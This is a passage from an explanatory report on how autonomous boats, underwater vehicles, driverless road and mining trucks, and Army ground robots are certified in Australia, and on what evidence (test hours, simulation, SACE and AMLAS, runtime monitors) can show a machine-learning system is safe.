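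Testers could set different limits for the open sea, harbour approaches and narrow channels, then record when the boat detects each vessel, when it turns and how close it comes. Experienced mariners could judge the tracks without knowing whether software or a person was steering. They would still disagree about some tracks, because good officers sometimes choose different manoeuvres.

For large vessels, the Classification Authority requires the remote station to let human operators maintain a lookout. How well they can do this depends on the cameras and the radio link. A vehicle deep underwater cannot send live video by radio, so its software has to keep the lookout alone.

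### A British trial without a pass mark

The Royal Navy learned how much these definitions matter after fitting an ordinary Pacific 24 boat with an autonomy package. In October 2023, a British naval authority certified the boat for remote operation with nobody on board, but only for experiments within limited areas. Baker and Balfour's *Certifying for Operate Safely* describes a demonstration before certifying officials. The trial team had success criteria for its own experiment, but the officials had no specific criteria for deciding whether the boat was safe, so a successful run could impress them and still leave that question open.

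The classification society Lloyd's Register offered a commercial certificate for uncrewed systems, but Baker and Balfour say it mainly checked basic functions, such as whether a vessel starts and stops on command. It did not cover stopping distance or how far away the vessel could identify an object, both of which are essential for avoiding a collision.

Removing the crew also made it less clear who had to supply the safety evidence. In Britain, as in Australia, one body normally shows that a vessel is safe to operate, and another shows that its crew will operate it safely. With nobody on board, officials asked the engineering team to address the risks to other people on the water, although keeping the boat away from them was partly the operator's job.

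Baker and Balfour, who both worked on British naval projects, ask whether distrust leads officials to demand more of autonomous boats than of crewed ones. That may be true, but crewed vessels have centuries of accident records, so asking for some extra evidence is reasonable until autonomous boats have a record too. The lesson for the minehunting boat is to agree on the pass criteria, and on who will meet each one, before the trial starts.

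### A functional-safety analysis of collision avoidance

*A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) offers a more systematic way to choose the evidence. Functional safety concerns equipment that has to work correctly to prevent an accident. The main general standard, IEC 61508, gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with stricter requirements at higher levels. IEC 61508 was written for conventional, predictable equipment, so the paper supplements it with IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI.

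Their example is a fully autonomous vessel that uses a deep neural network to identify objects in camera images and then plans a safe path. The analysis has four steps:

1. Engineers analyse the hazards and set the SIL, as they would for equipment without AI.
2. They classify how the vessel uses AI. This one is Level A1, because the AI can make decisions automatically. (These levels are separate from the naval autonomy levels.)
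3. They classify how well anyone can assure the technology. Existing standards are enough for Class 1, Class 2 needs additional methods, and Class 3 has no adequate methods. The example is Class 2 because the network does not learn at sea and radar provides a second source of information.
4. They set requirements for collecting data, for learning from it and for producing decisions.

For the learning stage, Barker and colleagues work through one property, "specifiability", or how precisely engineers can define what the network must recognise. The training data should cover the relevant objects, weather, locations and backgrounds. The people labelling the images need written guidelines, and independent reviewers should check a random sample.

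Barker and colleagues call this part of the analysis quantitative, but they give no SIL, failure rate or number of images for the example. An engineer could continue by using the standard's general figures. According to Lundteigen, a safety function needed no more than about once a year may fail up to 10 per cent of the times it is needed at SIL 1, 1 per cent at SIL 2, 0.1 per cent at SIL 3 and 0.01 per cent at SIL 4. For functions needed more often, the standard uses the number of dangerous failures per hour.

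Suppose that once every two years another vessel fails to give way and only the minehunting boat's software can prevent a collision. If the Navy will accept one such collision in 1,000 years, the highest acceptable failure probability is

0.001 collisions per year ÷ 0.5 dangerous encounters per year = 0.002,

or 0.2 per cent, which falls within SIL 2.

Suppose the cameras miss 5 per cent of vessels and the radar misses 4 per cent. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same vessel in 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2 per cent of encounters, which uses up the whole allowance and leaves none for the steering or the planning software. The misses are probably not independent, because a low plastic kayak in choppy water is hard for either sensor to detect. If kayaks make up 1 per cent of the dangerous encounters and both sensors miss all of them, the overall figure rises to about 1.2 per cent. This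 exceeds the SIL 2 limit, and kayakers bear most of the risk.

Barker and colleagues advise against making safety depend solely on Class 3 technology, such as a controller that keeps learning at sea. Developers can stop it from learning in service, have a simpler system check its decisions, or give it a safe fallback. They can also start by confining it to a small area and having an operator approve each decision, then relax these limits as evidence accumulates.

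The method requires a builder to specify what the network must recognise and links that to a risk target, but good labels do not prove that the network will detect a kayak. Barker and colleagues intend the method as one part of a safety case and acknowledge that it takes a lot of work.

### Ghost Shark

Ghost Shark is an extra-large autonomous undersea vehicle for long-range surveillance and strike. The Navy and Defence's science organisation developed it with Anduril Australia, part of an American defence company. Defence ordered three prototypes through ASCA, its accelerator for new technology, and received the first in April 2024. By August that year, the partners had jointly committed $140 million, and Defence announced a further $20.1 million co-investment to prepare for production.

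The government followed with a $1.7 billion contract in September 2025. Less than two months later, according to Shephard's *Anduril Australia shows first Ghost Shark for RAN at factory opening*, Anduril displayed the first production vehicle at its new Sydney factory, about a year and a half after delivery of the first prototype. In April 2026, the Navy named the unit that will operate the vehicles, as Defense Studies' *Australian Navy Navy Names Autonomous Systems Unit* (2026) reported.

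Engineers can test prototypes while a factory is being prepared, so this speed does not show that Defence cut corners. But the design of the first production vehicle must have been largely settled before the contract. If later trials show that it needs another sensor, for example, fitting one could be expensive.

In August 2026, Admiral Mark Hammond, the Chief of the Defence Force, said Ghost Shark's AI lets it behave "much like a crewed submarine" and "prioritise safety of mariners on the surface and underwater", according to a transcript from the Australian Department of Defence (2026). This is Defence's clearest public statement about the vehicle's safety behaviour.

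To test the second claim, Defence would have to say what "prioritise" means when the vehicle needs to surface. A vehicle that listens for engines could miss a yacht under sail or a fishing boat drifting with its engine off. Testers would need to know how often it detects quiet boats, how long it waits before coming up and what it does if its battery is nearly empty. They would also need to know whether a commander can change these priorities in wartime.

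Defence does not appear to have published a certificate, permit, safety case or trial results for Ghost Shark. It is also unclear which classification rules apply to it. The first prototype arrived a month before the Classification Authority issued its first rules for autonomous vessels. According to the defence industry association AIDN, the framework was to cover new projects not yet in design, and existing vessels would move to it over time.

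Some secrecy is reasonable, as with the MQ-28, but Defence could disclose whether the vehicle holds a full certificate or only a permit, how many hours it has spent at sea and whether it has had any collisions or near misses. Outside scrutiny would be especially useful because in October 2025 Hammond was both the Defence Seaworthiness Authority and the head of the service buying the vehicle.

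## How are driverless vehicles and ground robots approved?

Companies cannot yet run driverless vehicles commercially on Australia's public roads, because the national law for approving them is unfinished. Mines have used driverless trucks on their own sites for well over a decade, under workplace safety law. The Army is testing robotic vehicles, but has published much less about its approval process than Defence's aviation and naval authorities have about theirs.

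### The planned law for public roads

SAE J3016 grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The National Transport Commission, which drafts model road laws for the states, is preparing for Levels 3 to 5, where nobody has to watch the road while the system is driving. Tesla's "FSD (Supervised)", which reached Australia in September 2025, is Level 2, so its driver remains responsible.

Under the planned Automated Vehicle Safety Law (AVSL), a corporation would be responsible for the driving system's safety. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Automated vehicles* calls this corporation the Automated Driving System Entity (ADSE). A new regulator would oversee it, and a public register would show which corporation answers for which system. Before certification, according to the National Transport Commission's *Making sure the Automated Driving System is safe*, the corporation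 would have to show that it has:

- a corporate presence in Australia
- enough money
- the ability to record and share data
- a safety management system
- a protocol for dealing with police and emergency services.

The corporation's general safety duty would last for the system's whole design life. Suppose a company sells a driverless van in 2028, and five years later road crews switch to a new type of barrier that the van often fails to recognise. The company could not rely on its 2028 approval and would have to fix the software, keep the van away from roadworks or recall it. More detailed duties, reporting obligations and some prescriptive rules would support the general duty, according to the National Transport Commission's *Keeping the Automated Driving System safe when it is on-road*. The commission's earlier policy work used SFARP wording for the general duty, but this could change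 before the law passes.

The emergency-services protocol deals with a problem already seen overseas. In July 2026, the American road safety regulator warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to recognise flares, smoke and traffic cones.

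Australia's timetable has slipped repeatedly. In 2017 ministers aimed to have a complete system by 2020, but later moved the date to 2026. The Infrastructure and Transport Ministers' Meeting (2025) agreed to allow "conditional deployment" in selected locations from 2027, with national readiness "as soon as practical thereafter". The federal government has shown some industry groups a draft Automated Vehicle Safety Bill 2026 but has not published it, according to techAU's *Tesla asks the Senate to fast-track Australia's driverless car law*. Tesla told a Senate inquiry in October that it expected the law in 2029, a date techAU could not find in any government document.

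Part of the delay comes from the division of powers. The Commonwealth controls which vehicles companies may supply and would regulate the driving system in service, but the states and territories control road rules, enforcement, registration and insurance. Jobs are also in dispute. The Transport Workers Union wants governments to reserve 95 per cent of transport jobs for human drivers at first, as Information Age's *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027* reports. For now, developers can test driverless vehicles on public roads only under state and territory trial schemes.

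### The United Nations regulation

Australia intends to adopt a UN regulation as its technical standard for automated driving systems. A UN vehicle standards forum approved the text on 24 June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described it as part of the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. The regulation is not yet in force and can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's member countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

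The UN regulation relies on a safety case. All About Industries' *UN Releases Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* lists the main requirements: an audited safety management system, proof that tests and simulations are credible, in-service monitoring, and a safety data recorder. Authorities would then evaluate the manufacturer's claims, arguments and evidence.

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the new rules require the manufacturer to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Passing this test would not by itself satisfy an Australian operator's SFARP duty. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring clubs as well as motor sport, supports the rules but describes them as the beginning of a framework and not "the definitive validation"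 of the technology.

### Three standards and a pedestrian in the dust

A manufacturer can use three published standards to build much of this kind of safety case. Suppose a driverless supply truck is following another vehicle along an unsealed road at 60 km/h, and dust hides a pedestrian walking ahead.

**ISO 26262**, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers failures in a road vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their software. For example, the truck's radar might lose power, leaving only a camera that cannot see through the dust. Engineers rate the hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the truck is in that situation and how easily a person could prevent the harm. These ratings determine the hazard's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D.

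Removing the driver tends to raise the level. A life-threatening failure in a common situation rates B if almost any driver could bring the vehicle under control, but D if nobody can. At D, the usual target for random hardware faults is fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours of operation. The evidence includes analyses of how each part can fail and tests in which engineers deliberately cause faults.

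**ISO 21448** (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers unsafe behaviour that occurs when nothing has failed. For example, a driverless truck's laser scanner may detect both dust and a pedestrian, and its software may delete both as noise. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such mistakes, then improve the sensors or restrict where and how the truck drives. They also have to search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of.

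In this case, a speed limit might be enough. If the truck reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared on gravel, it needs about 55 metres to stop from 60 km/h. If it can detect a person through the dust only within 20 metres, it has to slow to about 34 km/h. This works only if the truck can estimate how far it can see, so testers need to check that too.

**UL 4600**, an American standard published in 2020 and since revised, covers the safety case for the whole vehicle and the people who support it. Developers should explain in the case who cleans the sensors, what a remote operator does when the truck signals for help, and how the next vehicle will avoid a truck that has stopped in the dust. The standard lists many hazards and weak arguments to check for, and requires an independent assessment. Developers must also track measurements that could prove the case wrong,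 such as how often the truck detects people later than they assumed.

UL 4600 doesn't set a minimum level of safety, so two trucks could both conform to it and have quite different accident rates. None of the three standards specifies how many test kilometres would be enough.

### How mines keep people and trucks apart

Mines avoid much of the hidden-pedestrian problem by keeping pedestrians off the roads that driverless trucks use. At the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Western Australia, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes of material, according to company figures in The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

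*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) is the state's code of practice, published by its Department of Mines and Petroleum. It covers loaders, drills and bulldozers as well as trucks, but excludes drones and purely remote-controlled machines. The department worked with the international committee then drafting ISO 17757, a standard for autonomous earth-moving machinery.

The code divides the work between "system builders" and "system operators". Builders should choose the standards a machine will meet, supply test evidence and tell the mine about the remaining risks. The mine should assess its own site, train everyone there and manage changes. It should also check the equipment it supplies, such as radios and positioning systems, because a well-designed truck can still be dangerous on a poor network.

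The code advises mines to separate driverless vehicles from crewed ones where possible. Other controls include stopping work in bad weather, changing routes, reducing speed, and designing systems to fail to a safe state. Protective equipment and rules for workers rank below measures that remove the danger.

The code's legal references are out of date. The department issued it under the *Mines Safety and Inspection Act 1994*, but Western Australia moved mine safety to new work health and safety laws in 2022. WorkSafe Western Australia's web page for the code, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, still cites the 1994 Act. *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, the entry in the federal government's business directory, ABLIS, links the code to the current type of law. The code's safety advice remains useful, but a mine should check which approvals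 it needs today.

### A collision with a water cart

WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* shows how separation can fail. During a night shift at an open-pit mine, a control room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart realised too late that the truck was going to turn, and the vehicles collided. The driver had minor injuries, and the truck had significant damage.

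The truck detected the water cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not respond in time. If the cart was travelling at the same speed, a 100-metre gap between them would have closed in 4.5 seconds. The cart had a display showing the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware where the truck was going.

The investigators also blamed inadequate procedures for changing roads in the control system. A fault analysis under ISO 26262 would probably have missed this, because the investigators identified no broken part. Engineers using ISO 21448 might have found that the truck reacted too slowly to oncoming traffic. A safety case for the whole operation should have included the claim that the actual roads match those in the control system, which someone inspecting the site could have disproved.

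PACE Today mentioned this collision when reporting the code's launch, so it happened before the code. Accidents continued after the launch. In 2019, a collision at BHP's Jimblebar mine followed sudden bad weather. According to Fully Loaded, BHP confirmed that it had not applied its speed restrictions to the driverless fleet, and the regulator issued an improvement notice. As at the Docklands drone show, the operator should have slowed or stopped the machines because of the weather.

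The two cases suggest that a mine's procedures need as much scrutiny as its trucks. They don't support a comparison with human drivers, because that would require accident rates for similar trucks doing similar work.

### What the Army has tested

The Army's leader-follower trucks copy the path of a crewed vehicle in front. Deakin University developed the technology, using modified 40M cargo trucks. The Army first tested a five-vehicle convoy for two weeks at its Monegeetta proving ground in Victoria (Australian Department of Defence, *Autonomous truck project passes major milestone*, 2021). On 6 June 2023, four autonomous trucks followed a crewed leader on two public highways between Mangalore Airfield and Puckapunyal. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) reported that the trial tested whether the trucks stopped safely and kept their distance in traffic.

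It was sensible to test on a closed site before a highway, but the highway trial mainly provides evidence about how well a truck can follow a leader. The leader's driver chose the route and judged the junctions, so the results do not show that a truck could have made the trip alone.

The Army also has 20 M113AS4 armoured carriers that can operate with or without a crew. The Australian Department of Defence's *Morrison Government boosts investment in Army's autonomous vehicle fleet* (2020) describes them as vehicles for experiments. BAE Systems Australia, which converted them, told Janes that it had used the M113AS4 to demonstrate one operator controlling four vehicles.

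An optionally crewed vehicle needs two safety arguments, one for operating with a crew and one for operating without. When people are inside, the vehicle has to protect them, but they may be able to take over if the software makes a mistake. If nobody is aboard, other equipment has to do the crew's work, including noticing smoke or a person beside the tracks. Switching between the two modes also creates hazards. For example, a remote operator could start the engine while a mechanic is still inside, so the vehicle needs a reliable way to lock out remote commands.

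Several newer vehicles are less mature. In February 2026, BAE completed trials of remote driving, waypoint following and obstacle avoidance with ATLAS, a prototype that can carry a gun turret (Taylor, 2026, *Autonomous uncrewed ground vehicle trials completed in Australia by BAE Systems*). BladeHaul, which Thales Australia unveiled in October, can carry more than 10 tons but has no working autonomy system yet. It also lacks the V-shaped hull that would protect a crew from mines (Defense News, 2026, *Thales Australia tackles heavy battlefield logistics with new big-rig robot*). Omitting that hull makes sense for an uncrewed cargo vehicle, but the Army could not rely on the same safety evidence if it later put soldiers on board.

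Bomb-disposal robots are easier to assure when an operator controls each movement. L3Harris has delivered its T4 and T7 robots to the ADF, and *L3Harris delivers multimission robotic systems to Australian Defense Force* (Daigle, 2026) reports that ADF personnel completed intensive training with them. The main questions for operator-controlled robots are whether the controls and radio link work, what the robot does if the link fails, and whether its operator is competent.

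### Which land safety rules apply?

The SFARP duty covers soldiers, contractors and bystanders, subject to the defence exceptions, and Defence's AI policy applies where a vehicle uses AI. State road law applies only in part. Section 123 of the *Defence Act 1903* exempts ADF members from state laws that would require them to hold a licence for a Defence vehicle or register it. It is less clear how this exemption applies when nobody is driving, or when a university engineer runs the trial. The Department of Infrastructure's public description of the AVSL does not mention military vehicles, so their position under the new law is also uncertain.

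Defence has a land safety authority but does not appear to have published a land equivalent of DASA's rules for uncrewed aircraft or the naval classification rules for autonomous vessels. **The Army's detailed requirements for approving an autonomous ground vehicle are therefore not public.** Outsiders cannot see:

- when a trial needs a safety driver on board
- how reliably a vehicle has to detect people
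- how much its software may change before it needs new tests
- who can approve its use near the public.

The safety evidence for the 2023 highway trial does not appear to be public either, so it is hard to tell how demanding the approval was. The Army may have thorough internal requirements, but a small company designing a ground robot would benefit from a public version, as drone makers do from DASA's published requirements.

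Ferguson (2026), an industry observer, asks in *Embracing autonomy in the land domain* how anyone is to validate the "plethora of autonomous systems on the market" and make them work together. According to the Australian Department of Defence, its LAND 135 project for land robots includes "attritable" vehicles, meaning ones cheap enough to lose in combat. Validation will have to cover these too, because being cheap does not make a vehicle any less dangerous to nearby soldiers.

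### Why evidence from roads and mines may not carry over

The leader-follower contract aimed at off-road travel in "complex, unstructured" terrain, according to Army Technology's *Australian Army's autonomous truck project completes road trials*. Unlike a highway, a bush track may lack lane markings and a surface of fairly constant grip. Tall grass registers as an obstacle on a laser scanner although a truck can drive through it, but it can hide a rock or a soldier lying down. The truck won't get far if its software treats all grass as solid, but it may run someone over if the software treats grass as empty space.

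Braking results are also hard to transfer. The truck in the earlier example needs about 55 metres to stop from 60 km/h on gravel. If mud halves its braking force, it needs about 101 metres. Driving in convoy also reduces visibility, because each follower drives in the dust of the truck ahead. A person could step onto the track after the leader has passed, so each follower has to detect people for itself.

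Mines are a closer match for dust and rough ground, but mine operators control who is on site. They can train every worker, put a tracking unit in every vehicle and close roads. The Army can do much the same on its own training areas. On operations, it cannot fit tracking units to farmers' utes, and its own troops might have to switch theirs off because the signals would reveal their position. They might have to switch off radar and laser scanners for the same reason, leaving a vehicle to drive with fewer sensors than it had in the trials.

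An enemy can also look for conditions that confuse the software. At a mine, perhaps one trip in 10,000 meets a pattern of dust and shadow that makes a truck stop. An enemy who discovers that pattern could reproduce it on every trip through a defended area. Failure rates from peacetime driving, however accurately measured, would then be of little use for predicting failures there. Assessing attacks on the vehicle's software and radio links requires separate evidence.

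The hardest conflict is over when a vehicle should stop. On roads and in mines, a driverless vehicle that cannot interpret its surroundings can usually stop, preferably out of the way. In an ambush, a stopped truck may trap the soldiers behind it, and an enemy could halt a whole convoy by standing in the road. But if the Army lets the truck keep going, it may hit a civilian. Better sensors would not fully solve this, since they can't detect why a person is in the road. Commanders need to decide beforehand who can override a stop and when, and testers need to check that nobody can use the override by accident in peacetime.

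### Which civil standards could Defence adopt?

| Standard or rule | Use as it stands | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Electronic failures in wheeled trucks | Adaptation for tracked vehicles and weapons |
| ISO 21448 | Driving on ordinary roads | Off-road conditions and deliberate deception |
| UL 4600 | Structure of the safety case | Military hazards and pass marks set by Defence |
| WA mining code | Safety practices in depots and closed training areas | Army roles and approvals; a substitute for separation elsewhere |
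| UN regulation, once in force | Wheeled vehicles on public roads | Tracked vehicles, off-road driving and stopping under attack |

ISO 26262 is one of the easier standards to adopt, but it still needs to be applied with care. Under it, engineers rate a hazard partly by how often the vehicle is in a given situation. A civilian truck may rarely drive at night without lights, but an Army truck might do so every night of an exercise. The method still works if the Army uses its own figures instead of copying the truck maker's ratings.

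GlobalAutoRegs lists the UN regulation as covering cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles. The regulation's parent treaty concerns wheeled vehicles, so the regulation does not cover the tracked M113AS4. A supply truck could meet the regulation for highway driving and have a second safety case for off-road use. It would then need a dependable way to detect when it has left the conditions the first case covers.

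Defence could also borrow the ADSE idea of one organisation with a safety duty for a system's whole design life. Under Defence's current rules, a new Accountable Officer takes over at each stage, and the vehicle's builder may have moved on by the time a problem appears. A long-term support contract could make the builder responsible for monitoring the driving software, reporting its mistakes and correcting them. Defence would have to give the builder enough operating data to do this, including some classified data. It would also keep its own duty to the soldiers and civilians near the vehicle.

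## What evidence can show that a system built on machine learning is safe?

The driverless supply truck on the dusty road relies on a neural network to recognise a pedestrian before it can brake. No single kind of evidence can show that the network is good enough. Developers can run trials and simulations, document how they trained the network, add a simpler system that can override it, and prove some of its properties mathematically. None of these methods deals well with situations that nobody thought to include.

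### Why conventional software standards fall short

*MIL-STD-882E* is the US Department of Defense's general standard for system safety, so Australian projects that buy American equipment may well receive evidence based on it. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the version of 27 September 2023 as current. Reviewers have identified 62 gaps in the standard. According to a 2024 briefing by DeLuca, the US Air Force would publish any replacement, MIL-STD-882F, in increments.

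Engineers using the standard rate each hazard by severity and probability. They can often estimate how likely a pump is to fail from the records of similar pumps, but software doesn't wear out. A programming mistake is there from the first day and causes trouble whenever the right input arrives. For software, the standard therefore looks at how much control the program has, as well as how severe the accident could be. Together these give a criticality index, with 1 the most demanding:

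| Role of the software | Could kill someone | Could permanently injure someone |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the machine, and nothing can step in | 1 | 1 |
| Controls the machine, but an independent safeguard has time to step in | 1 | 2 |
| Controls the machine alongside redundant safeguards | 2 | 3 |
| Gives an operator information that influences decisions | 3 | 4 |

At index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the safety functions in depth. They can skip the code analysis at index 2, and also the design analysis at index 3. At index 4, they need only do the safety tests. A team that leaves index 1 work unfinished has to record the software as a high risk.

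The driverless truck's braking for pedestrians is an index 1 function, because a mistake could kill someone and a remote operator could not react in time. If the function used ordinary software with the requirement "if the radar reports an object closer than the stopping distance, apply full brakes", an engineer could point to the lines of code that do this and test them with objects just inside and just outside that distance.

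Aniculaesei (2026) explains in *Regulatory Frameworks and Development Standards for Civilian Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that traceability, the link from requirement to code to test, is central to ISO 26262 and to DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. Aniculaesei also found that European drone approvals, which use the SORA method, do not prescribe a comparable development process for software.

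Engineers can't trace a requirement such as "recognise a person 30 metres ahead" to specific lines of a neural network's code, because the code multiplies and adds numbers in much the same way for every image. One picture of an empty road could run nearly every line, so a test team could report full code coverage without testing the network on a picture of a person. What the network recognises depends on millions of numbers set during training, and engineers generally can't identify which ones enable it to recognise a kneeling soldier. A code review can still find programming errors, but it can't show that the network will recognise the soldier.

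AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* says that hazards from AI and autonomy should be handled through the US military standard's process, but a slide in DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024) describes current safety requirements as "likely not adapted" to AI. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that the military standard gives little detail on which precautions suit which level of risk, and proposes borrowing them from ISO 26262. Those precautions would not help if a truck's neural network mistook a soldier for a bush.

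Australian projects had trouble with software evidence before machine learning was common. Reinhardt (2013), in *Safety Assurance of Aviation Systems*, reviewed past projects and linked weak software assurance to certification delays and risks that remained in service.

MIL-STD-882E calls for the lowest acceptable risk "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance", but the legal SFARP duty gives cost much less weight. A supplier could therefore complete every task in the American standard without showing that the Army has met its duty.

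### How much testing would be enough?

Suppose the truck makes dangerous mistakes at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of driving *n* hours without one is e^(−λn). If a team has seen no failures, it can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would have given it less than a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. Setting e^(−λn) to 0.05 gives an upper limit of

λ ≈ 3/*n*.

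To show that the truck makes fewer than one dangerous mistake per million hours, the Army would need three million hours of driving without one. One truck driving day and night would take about 340 years. A hundred trucks, each driving 2,000 hours a year, would take 15 years, and a single dangerous mistake would raise the hours needed to about 4.7 million.

Less demanding targets are feasible to test. Showing that a SAIL IV drone meets CASA's limit of one loss of control in 10,000 hours would take 30,000 hours without a failure, which a busy fleet could fly in a few years. The SAIL VI limit would again require three million hours.

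Testers can save time by staging the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it. If the truck stops for a dummy in all 3,000 staged encounters, the same formula shows that it misses fewer than one person in 1,000. If it meets someone in its path once every 500 hours of operation, the rate of dangerous misses is below one in 500,000 hours. At ten minutes per encounter, the trial would take about 500 hours.

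That result depends on how well the staged encounters represent real ones. Running the truck 3,000 times at the same dummy on the same morning would be closer to one test than to 3,000. The calculation also assumes that the Army knows how often people step in front of its trucks, and that the software stays the same throughout. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

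When a team cannot demonstrate a very low failure rate, it can often reduce the number of dangerous encounters instead. For example, closing a road to pedestrians might cut encounters with them by 99 per cent. This would reduce the risk as much as making the neural network fail a hundred times less often per encounter, and it is much easier to check.

### What simulation adds

A simulator can stage a million encounters in the time it takes to run a few hundred at a proving ground. It can include situations too dangerous to try with people, such as a child running out from behind a trailer. Developers can also use it to replay every past failure after each change to the software.

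Real trials are most valuable in the conditions a simulator models worst, because even a million simulated successes show only that the network can cope with the simulator's version of the world. Suppose the simulator is accurate for 98 per cent of real encounters, but the other 2 per cent involve wet, clumping dust that it models badly. The network could miss everyone in the wet dust, so the simulation alone cannot rule out an overall miss rate of about 2 per cent. If the team then stages 300 real encounters in wet dust with no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate falls to 1 per cent in those conditions and to roughly 0.02 per cent overall.

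To validate the simulator, the team has to run the same encounters in simulation and on the track, and compare more than the final result. The truck may stop in time in both, but if it first detects the dummy at 45 metres in the simulator and at 31 metres on the track, the simulator overstates the detection range and the next real encounter could end in a collision. Vehicle dynamics, sensors and human behaviour each need their own comparison. It is fairly easy to check how well the simulator reproduces braking, harder to check dust, and hardest to check the behaviour of a soldier under fire.

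The comparison between simulation and track tests is valid only over the range of conditions that the team tested. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that simulators cannot fully reproduce battle, because it is almost impossible to assemble data covering every aspect of such a changeable environment. A team can still use simulation to find failures in battlefield conditions, since a failure that testers can reproduce on the track is real even if the simulator is flawed. The team should be much more cautious about treating simulated successes in those conditions as proof of safety.

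### SACE and AMLAS

Trials and simulations need a plan that sets out which situations matter and why. Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for this. SACE (2022) covers a whole autonomous system in a complex environment, and AMLAS (2021) covers a machine-learning component within such a system. Each stage of both methods produces part of a safety case.

Suppose the Army limits its truck to 40 km/h, by day, on unsealed roads in a training area. With the same reaction time and braking as before, it needs about 26 metres to stop. The eight stages of SACE would run roughly as follows:

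| SACE stage | What the team does for the truck |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Describes the roads, weather, dust, traffic and people |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Finds dangerous combinations, such as a person walking in the dust behind the lead vehicle |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Decides what safe behaviour is: never drive too fast to stop within the visible distance |
| 4. Safety requirements | Makes this precise: detect a person by 30 metres and brake within half a second |
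| 5. Design | Divides the requirements among cameras, network and brakes, and checks that nothing is lost |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Analyses faults, such as a camera that freezes on its last image |
| 7. Out-of-context operation | Plans what the truck does if fog or darkness takes it outside stage 1 |
| 8. Verification | Shows through trials, simulation and analysis that it meets the requirements |

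Stage 7 is particularly useful for the military because an autonomous vehicle will eventually end up somewhere its designers did not intend. It must be able to detect this and respond safely.

The requirement to detect people by 30 metres falls mainly on the neural network, and AMLAS takes it from there in six stages.

1. **Scope.** The team describes what the network does, what surrounds it and which safety requirement it has to meet. If radar also looks for people, the network may have an easier target.
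2. **Requirements.** The team turns "detect a person" into something it can measure, for example at least 99.9 per cent of people detected by 30 metres, including those who are kneeling, lying down or wearing camouflage. It has to specify encounters as well as images. A network that misses 10 per cent of single images would miss three in a row only once in 1,000 times if the misses were independent. They usually aren't, because dust that hides a soldier in one image probably hides the same soldier in the next.
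3. **Data.** The team collects images that are relevant, complete, accurately labelled and balanced. Ten thousand pictures of city pedestrians would fail on relevance. The team also sets some images aside for the final check.
4. **Learning.** Developers choose a type of network, train it and test it as they go, recording their reasons. A larger network may recognise more people but take too long over each image.
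5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the finished network on data it has never seen. To support the 99.9 per cent figure with 95 per cent confidence, they need about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the network in the truck and checks it with the real camera and computer. If the computer overheats and processes five images a second instead of ten, the laboratory results no longer apply.

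Machine learning leaves no link between a requirement and the code, so AMLAS links the requirement to data and the data to test results. A reviewer who doubts that the network can recognise people lying down can look at the requirement, count the training images of people in that position, and check the verification results for that position separately.

Neither method sets a pass mark, so the 99.9 per cent figure has to come from the hazard analysis. A team that forgets cyclists at the start can complete every stage correctly and still produce a truck that hits them. AMLAS was also written mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. A controller that learns by trial and error needs additional methods, because its own actions affect the data it learns from.

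### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks a complicated system's behaviour and takes over when that behaviour becomes unsafe. For the truck, the monitor could be a laser scanner with a few hundred lines of ordinary software that brakes for any solid object within stopping distance, regardless of the neural network's output. Engineers can trace and test this code in the conventional way.

A monitor can greatly reduce the amount of testing. To show directly that the truck misses fewer than one person in 100,000, testers would need 300,000 encounters without a miss. If the network misses one person in 1,000, the monitor misses one in 100, and the misses are independent, together they miss one in 100,000, and testers can check the two parts with about 3,300 encounters. But the misses may coincide, as with the minehunting boat's cameras and radar, so testers should also try the monitor on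 the cases the network gets wrong.

False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. A monitor that checks the road ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. Even if one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the truck brakes unnecessarily about every three hours. Crews may then switch the monitor off, or following trucks may run into the one that stopped.

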